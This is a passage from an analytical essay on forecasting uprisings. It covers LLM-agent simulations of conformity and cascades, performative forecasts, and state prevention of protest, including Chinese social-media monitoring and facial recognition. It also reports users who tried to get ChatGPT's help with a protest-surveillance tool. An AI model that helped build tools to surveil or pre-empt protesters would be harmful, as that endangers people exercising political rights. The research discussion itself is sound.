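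The agents first stated their views in private, then held two rounds of discussion with eight speakers each. Next, YS inserted a message from an open dissenter who had serious concerns and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" Two more rounds followed, with ten speakers each. A program scored the statements by looking for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable". An opponent counted as conforming if their public statements were supportive or neutral. A cascade was a rise of more than 30 percentage points in open opposition after the dissenter spoke.

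The table's last column shows conformity when YS removed both the goal of fitting in and the description of what others seemed to think.

| Model | Opponents who conformed | Scenarios with a cascade | Conformed without these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 14% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 15% | 89% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 48% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 6% | 70% |
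| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 10% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 9% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 0% | 92% |

YS concludes that simulations of this kind probably overstate how stable norms are, because human societies are known for sudden collapses of false consensus. If so, a forecaster who relied on these simulations would miss the same events that structural models miss.

### Are people more fragile than the agents?

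The conformity seems real. Most opponents still conformed without the two prompts, though the scenarios continued to describe who had endorsed the policy, and YS had asked for endorsements that made dissent socially damaging. But the published cascade rates come from agents told to fit in, so an agent that keeps quiet after one person dissents may just be following instructions. Llama's conformity fell by 40 points without the prompts, so its cascade rate might have changed a lot too.

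Keyword scoring is a smaller problem than it appears. It could mistake an objection such as "I support the goal, but it will cost too much" for support because the sentence contains a supportive word. But when people read the statements from 100 GPT-4o-mini discussions, they found more conformity than the program did (70% against 58%) and the same share of cascades (3%). However, the same model had a cascade rate of 14% in the main experiment. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the rate may depend on details of the procedure that YS did not set out to study.

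Two rounds may also be too few for a cascade to appear. A cascade in Granovetter's model can look stalled for several rounds before it takes off, and a researcher who stopped at the second round would miss it. YS's agents speak in turn and can see everything said so far, so a cascade could spread within a single round, but only half of the agents speak in each round.

The conclusion also needs a human cascade rate for comparison, and nobody has measured one for this procedure. The Arab Spring and the fall of the Berlin Wall show that a single event can occasionally end a false consensus, but not how often, and earlier self-immolations in Tunisia had not done so. In the laboratory experiment on social conventions, the committed minority had to reach about 25% of a human group before the group switched conventions. YS used one dissenter in a group of about 20 and still got cascades in 16% of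 scenarios on average. The comparison is loose because changing a habit is different from admitting a hidden opinion, but the agents may be more prone to cascades than people are.

Another experiment gives a better reason to doubt that the agents behave as Kuran's theory predicts. YS tried two stronger messages on four of the models. In one, the dissenter claimed to have spoken privately to several people who shared the concerns. In the other, the dissenter reported an anonymous poll in which 80% of the group opposed the policy, which was true.

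| Message | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Am I the only one?" | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several people agree with me | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| A poll found 80% against | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The poll caused fewer cascades than the vaguer claim in every model that had any, though it should have had the largest effect if the agents stayed quiet only because they misjudged the majority. The agents may have distrusted a poll they had not heard of before, or language models may respond more to the tone of a conversation than to a number.

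### When language-model agents do cascade

Other experiments show that language models can tip suddenly. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small models that some of their ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then measured how likely the models were to accept it too. The probability rose steeply around a threshold. For a plausible claim, that threshold was three endorsements from experts, or more than nine from unreliable sources.

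They then connected 30 such agents in a network. Highly plausible claims spread to everyone, and implausible ones mostly failed. In a narrow range of plausibility between the two, the same claim under the same conditions sometimes spread to the whole group and sometimes didn't, much as in Granovetter's crowds. Once the agents reached a consensus, it lasted even after the researchers removed all the pressure that had created it.

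This fits YS's results, because agents that adopt the majority's view easily and abandon it reluctantly will conform quickly and then ignore a dissenter. But the researcher had in effect set the thresholds by describing each agent in words instead of writing an equation, so they were not a discovery about human nature. An agent described as credulous accepted the claim after one endorsement, while an agent described as sceptical never accepted it.

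The choice of language model can matter just as much. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, rewarded agents for agreeing on a name, then added a committed group that always used a different one. The committed share needed to win over the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. In YS's experiment, the cascade rate ranged from 0% to 48% between models. A forecaster could therefore make the same simulated country look stable or prone to sudden mobilization by switching language models.

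Hidden opposition may also disappear during a simulation. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) examines discussions in which hostile agents promote a false answer. Among agents that knew the right answer, 39.7% of those that publicly endorsed the false one privately believed it after the round, compared with 2.3% of those that corrected it. The agents that gave in may already have been unsure. But if going along with a crowd changes an agent's mind, a later cascade will have no private opposition to reveal in that agent. YS's agents had a standing reminder of their private beliefs, which a more open-ended simulation of a country might lack.

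### A simulated campaign to get out the vote

Language-model simulations look more successful when they can be compared with a human experiment. A 2012 study of 61 million Facebook users found that a message showing which friends had voted raised turnout, while a plain reminder had no detectable effect. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, repeated the experiment with 20,000 agents, using US census data for their personal characteristics and Twitter data for their connections.

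The simulation reproduced the main pattern. The message that named other voters clearly raised turnout, while the plain reminder had a much smaller effect that was often too weak to detect. However, the simulated effect sizes were far off.

| | Facebook experiment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Extra votes through contagion for each vote won directly | 4.7 | 0.4 |

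The agents were about ten times as responsive to the message as real users, but contagion between them was less than a tenth as strong relative to the direct effect. Contagion matters more for forecasting uprisings. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents saw the message for up to 30 days instead of one, and that the simulation left out face-to-face contact. Both explanations are reasonable, but a simulation without face-to-face contact would also miss much of what happens when protesters crowd into a square.

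Even the match in direction is weak evidence, because the Facebook experiment is famous and was probably in the language models' training data. The agents may have been repeating its result. Their votes also followed their stated intentions closely, which Shirani and Bayati take as a sign that intentions are a reliable guide. But the final prompt reminded each agent of its stated intention just before asking whether it had voted. Intentions were a poor guide for the Hong Kong students who planned to march in 2016, most of whom stayed away.

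### Calibrating a simulation against real uprisings

Calibration means adjusting a simulation until its output matches real data, but a simulation can match the data closely and still be useless for forecasting. In *Global Civil Unrest*, Braha (2012) analysed records of unrest in 170 countries from 1919 to 2008. His model of unrest spreading between regions closely reproduced how often years with few or many events occurred. Shuffling the years would not change those frequencies, so a model can match them perfectly without indicating which year will be violent.

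*SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a stricter test, with a method and data from *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (2024), on three online movements: MeToo, Black Lives Matter and the dispute over the abortion ruling Roe v. Wade. For each movement, language models played 300 prominent users and simple rules governed another 700. The researchers calibrated the simulation on about a week of real tweets and tested it on a different week. Simulated and real attitudes correlated at 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.45 to 0.73 for the best rule-only simulations.

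Holding back a week of data for testing is the right approach, but the test week came from the same movement as the rest of the data, and that movement was already under way. The data also covered tweets rather than protests. No single rule worked best for all three movements, so a forecaster would have to choose one before knowing what kind of movement was coming.

To calibrate a simulation of how uprisings begin, researchers would need records of who joined, in what order, and what they could see when they did. They would need the same records for small protests that never grew, since a simulation fitted only to successful uprisings would predict that every small protest becomes one. González's attendance data from Chile come closest, but they cover one country and a movement that the government tolerated. Experiments alone can't fill the gap. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence,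 and evolution of social norms* (2024) lists estimates of the critical minority that range from 3.5% to 40%, and a simulation would produce very different results at each end of that range.

The researchers would then have to fix every setting, including the choice of language model, and run the simulation on countries and years they had not used, most of them without an uprising. If 30 of 1,000 runs for a country ended in an uprising, the forecast would be 3%, with a margin of error of about one point. Ten thousand runs would reduce the margin to 0.3 points, but that margin covers only the randomness inside the simulation. More runs would not correct wrong thresholds. Scoring the forecasts would still take as many real uprisings as it does for any other system.

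Running YS's experiment with people would be much easier. If the true cascade rate among people were 40%, about 30 groups of 20 volunteers would usually be enough to show that it was higher than the agents' average of 16%. YS names such a comparison as the most immediate next step. The comparison would show whether the agents are too stable in a setting researchers can check, but it would not calibrate a simulation for a revolution, because the volunteers would risk only embarrassment.

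## Governments and protesters who react to forecasts

Unlike the people in a simulation, real governments and protesters can read a forecast, or notice the same signs as the forecaster, and change their plans. For example, a police chief who expects a march on Saturday can arrest its organisers on Friday. If the march then doesn't happen, the forecast counts as a false alarm, even if it was right about what would have happened without the arrests.

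### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes the behaviour it describes. In 1954, however, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued that a forecaster can in principle find a number that will still be accurate after people react to it, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts in its history of the problem.

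Suppose an uprising has a 60% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and the government's precautions lower that chance by one percentage point for every two points in the forecast. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because the precautions would lower the chance by 30 points, to 30%. The correct forecast is 40%, since the precautions would then lower the chance by 20 points, to 40%.

This works only if the government reacts gradually. Suppose instead that it bans all gatherings whenever the forecast is above 50%, and that the ban always works. Any forecast above 50% then leads to no uprising, while any forecast of 50% or less leaves the chance at 60%, so no single number is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma. It proposes making a separate forecast for each response, here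 60% without a ban and 0% with one. Both are correct whatever the government decides, but nobody can check the forecast for the response it rejects.

An accurate forecast may not be the most useful one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find well-calibrated predictions of events, even when the predictions influence those events, but warns that such predictions aren't always desirable. In the example with gradual precautions, the accurate forecast leaves a 40% chance of an uprising, whereas an exaggerated forecast of 100% would cut it to 10%. The exaggerated forecast would therefore be more useful to a government that wanted to avoid an uprising, at least until the government stopped trusting the forecaster.

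A public forecast can also make an uprising more likely by telling people that others are ready to join. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple formula for self-fulfilling forecasts:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability

where α, between 0 and 1, measures the forecast's influence. If the original probability is 10%, the forecast is 30% and α is 0.25, the new probability is 15%. Under this formula, a forecast that was right to begin with changes nothing.

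In Granovetter's threshold model, however, either of two very different forecasts can come true if everyone believes it. For example, the population with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 can settle at either 4% participation or close to 100%.

Direct evidence that published forecasts embolden protesters is hard to find. The nearest is in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024), which found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship. But people may react differently to a forecast than to posts about a strike in the next city. In the 2016 Hong Kong experiment, students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought became less likely to march. A public forecast of a large protest could therefore reduce turnout even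 if the government did nothing.

Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2024), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, interviewed 21 forecasting experts about the harm that forecasts can do. They report advice to consider what could go wrong before publishing a forecast in a conflict area, and to control who can see it. Restricting access reduces the risk of emboldening people, but if the government is among the few readers, it gets a head start on the protesters.

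### How prevention spoils a model's record

In this invented example, a forecaster covers 1,000 cases a year, each of them one country in one month. Warning signs, such as public calls for a march, appear in 100 cases. If governments do nothing, an uprising follows in 40 of these 100 cases and in 10 of the other 900. The forecaster's model raises an alarm whenever it estimates the risk of an uprising at more than 20%.

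In the first year, governments ignore the alarms. In the second, they act on every alarm and prevent three-quarters of the uprisings that would have followed. The forecaster then retrains the model on the second year's data and uses it in the third.

| | Year 1: alarms ignored | Year 2: governments act | Year 3: retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Uprisings after warning signs | 40 | 10 | 40 |
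| Other uprisings | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% | – |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 0% |

The alarms in the second year are as well founded as those in the first, but precision falls from 40% to 10%. Recall falls too, because most of the uprisings the model would have caught never happen. The retrained model then estimates the risk after warning signs at only 10%, too low for an alarm. Governments that rely on it take no precautions in the third year, and all 50 uprisings happen without an alarm.

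*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how predictions and the actions people base on them can change the distribution of future data. Forecasters could try to correct for this by recording arrests, bans and internet shutdowns alongside the warning signs. That would help if some governments acted and others in similar situations didn't. But in the second year of the example, governments acted every time, so the data include no cases where they didn't, and no algorithm could recover the 40% from them.

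A government can cause false alarms without seeing the forecast. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model of armed conflict whose test period began in January 2015. In February, Nigerian forces launched an offensive against the Islamist group Boko Haram. Fighting in the north-east declined, and the model's false alarms there increased. The paper suggests that the risk in such places might have been real even though no violence followed, in which case sending aid there would not have been wasteful.

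### Prevention in China

Chinese police can predict some protests from a calendar. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, studied the detention of dissidents from 1998 to 2014. Events that give people an obvious occasion to gather appeared to account for more than 20% of detentions. These detentions tended to be shorter than others and rely less on formal criminal procedure, which suggests the police were holding people until the date had passed. Truex measured how often the police acted in advance, but not how many protests they prevented.

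Authorities can read social media to anticipate protests that have no known date. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, tested how much warning such posts give, using 13.2 billion posts from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Their deliberately crude alarm went off whenever anyone in a prefecture (roughly a city and its surroundings) posted a word connected with strikes or anti-Japan protests. They tested it on 316 prefectures over three years, or 346,020 prefecture-days.

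| | Strikes | Anti-Japan protests |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 130 | 43 |
| Caught one day ahead | 115 | 42 |
| Prefecture-days flagged | 104,241 | 109,726 |
| Flagged days for each event caught | 906 | 2,613 |

Recall was excellent and precision was tiny, but checking the alarms would have taken little labor. Qin and colleagues needed about two hours to read all the posts about strikes from the 100 busiest prefecture-days. At that rate, one person could check three years of strike alarms for the whole country in 2,080 hours, about a year's work. The true precision is also somewhat higher than the table shows, because their list of events was incomplete. It was missing 14 of the 37 strikes they found in those 100 prefecture-days.

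They chose strikes and anti-Japan protests because the government was less likely to censor posts about them. Posts gave a weaker signal of more dangerous events. Related posts averaged 48 on the day before a strike, compared with 2.5 on a day without one. For violent clashes between the public and the authorities, the averages were 3.4 and 0.7. The method might therefore have detected fewer of the events that worried the government most.

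Two protests planned for 4 May 2013 suggest that officials can shrink a protest they see coming. Both were against local plants making paraxylene, an industrial chemical, one in Chengdu and the other in Kunming. Officials in Chengdu saw the calls to protest on Weibo, turned that weekend into working days and required students to be in school. A few hundred people protested there, while more than 10,000 did in Kunming. The cities may have differed in other ways, but a forecast of 10,000 protesters in each would have been far too high for Chengdu, perhaps only because officials there also expected a large protest and acted to prevent it.

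*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied a slower reaction, local police purchases of facial-recognition systems. It combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it.

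Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the systems reduced later unrest, because police had bought more of them where there had already been unrest, which would have biased a simple comparison of places with and without them. Certain weather conditions make unrest more likely, particularly when there is unrest elsewhere in China. This effect was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose police had previously bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where police had bought surveillance cameras as well. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no such difference, which supports the view that police use was responsible.

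Beraja and colleagues caution that their results don't mean China owes its stability mainly to AI. The effect is still large enough to mislead a forecaster. A model trained on years before police bought the AI would overestimate the unrest that the same conditions produce afterwards. The error would be greatest in the most restive places, because police there bought the most.

Language models could make surveillance cheaper. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on banned accounts. The users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media and to analyse screenshots announcing protests for Uyghur rights. They also used it to write promotional material about sending the tool's output to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. These requests show what the users wanted to build, but not whether the tool could predict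 a protest.

### The protests that remain

If governments mostly prevent the protests they can see coming, those that still happen will tend to be the ones that nobody saw coming. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, turn this idea into a model. The opposition can announce a protest, plan one secretly at some cost, or do nothing. The government looks for signs of protest and blocks it, for example by closing a square or cutting off the internet, if

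chance of protest > cost of blocking it / loss if it goes ahead

Suppose that blocking a protest does the government 3 points of harm and the protest itself would do 10. The government then blocks any protest it considers more than 30% likely. An opposition that expects this stops announcing its protests. Only protests the government thought unlikely go ahead, and an outside forecaster with the same information would have thought them unlikely too.

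The rule also implies that governments will be most eager to stop the protests that forecasters most want to predict. Suppose a government loses 3 points by blocking a protest. It will never block a small march that would lose it only 2 points, but it will block an uprising that would lose it 30 once the chance of one passes 10%. A forecaster could therefore predict small marches very well but miss every uprising in the same country.

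In March 2011, the Zimbabwean authorities heard that the opposition planned a march. They arrested organisers and deployed riot police, and no march took place. But the political scientist John Makumbe was sure that protest would come one day and that "the state structure will be caught napping" when it did.

Andirin and colleagues tested the idea with security alerts that the risk consultancy Crisis24 issued to its clients between 2010 and 2019. In the average country, the alerts flagged 46.5% of protest days at least a day in advance. Across seven periods of martial law or emergency rule, the chance that a month would pass without any protest flagged in advance rose by 37 percentage points in the six months after repression tightened. Overall protest declined by less. In Bahrain in 2011, for example, protests continued under martial law, but the alerts largely stopped flagging them beforehand.

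We would expect this if prevention mainly removes visible protests. But the researchers relied partly on accounts of events to decide when repression had tightened. When they used the official dates of martial law and emergency rule instead, the increase was only 15 points, which could have been due to chance.

Foreign pressure may make the problem worse. Andirin and colleagues found that violence against protesters and arrests at protests predicted new international sanctions, while prevention did not. In their model, a government that expects punishment for visible repression relies more on prevention, which makes the protests that still occur harder to forecast.

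Ritter and Conrad argue in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* that people who protest despite prevention are more determined than those who stay at home, so governments can't be sure that more repression will stop them. They used rainfall, which discourages protest but should not otherwise affect repression, to estimate how protest affected repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and American states from 1974 to 1995. More protest led to more repression only where governments were unlikely to have used prevention. This supports their argument indirectly, since nobody can measure a group's determination beforehand. If they are right, the protests used to train a model come mostly from determined groups, and the model may be a poor guide to everyone else.

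### How much prevention could explain

Many governments ignore warnings or handle them badly, as Nepal's did in 2025. Even China's government can fail to act in time. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 216 protests against the zero-COVID policy in 2022. The protests became more frequent over several months and peaked in late November. A week later, the government effectively ended the policy. If it had done so in October, a forecast of mass protest in November would have looked like a false alarm.

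Some protests grow too quickly for a warning to help. Around midnight on 29 March 2014, internet users in China noticed that an online encyclopedia had raised its hazard rating for paraxylene from low to high. The next morning, hundreds of people gathered in Maoming to protest plans for a large paraxylene plant, and tens of thousands later joined them.

Governments would have to be extremely good at preventing crises for prevention to explain most false alarms. In Goldstone and colleagues' worldwide test, only 18 of 251 alarms were right. For half of the alarms to have been right without prevention, governments would have to have averted about 108 crises, or six of every seven that the model correctly predicted. If they had instead averted one of every two, only 14% of the alarms would have been right without prevention, compared with the 7% that were right. The test covered civil wars and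 the collapse of democracies, but the arithmetic is the same for any model with similar precision.

Prevention could more easily explain why so many of the uprisings that occur are surprises. If half of all potential uprisings are visible in advance and governments can prevent only those, each one they prevent raises the share of surprises among the uprisings that still occur.

| Share of visible uprisings that governments prevent | Share of actual uprisings that were visible |
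|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% |

If governments prevent a quarter of the visible uprisings, the record hardly changes. They would have to prevent 80% of them before five in six of the uprisings that still occur came as a surprise. Nobody has measured the actual prevention rate. Beraja and colleagues found that additional facial recognition reduced ordinary unrest by a quarter, but that figure can't be used to estimate the effect of all prevention on uprisings. In Chengdu, officials seem to have reduced one protest by more than 90%, but they knew the exact date and acted before a crowd was on the streets.

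Prevention also can't explain surprises in countries where protest is legal and the authorities mostly allow it. Most of Brazil's protests in June 2013 were spontaneous, so there were few plans for the government to disrupt or for software to find.
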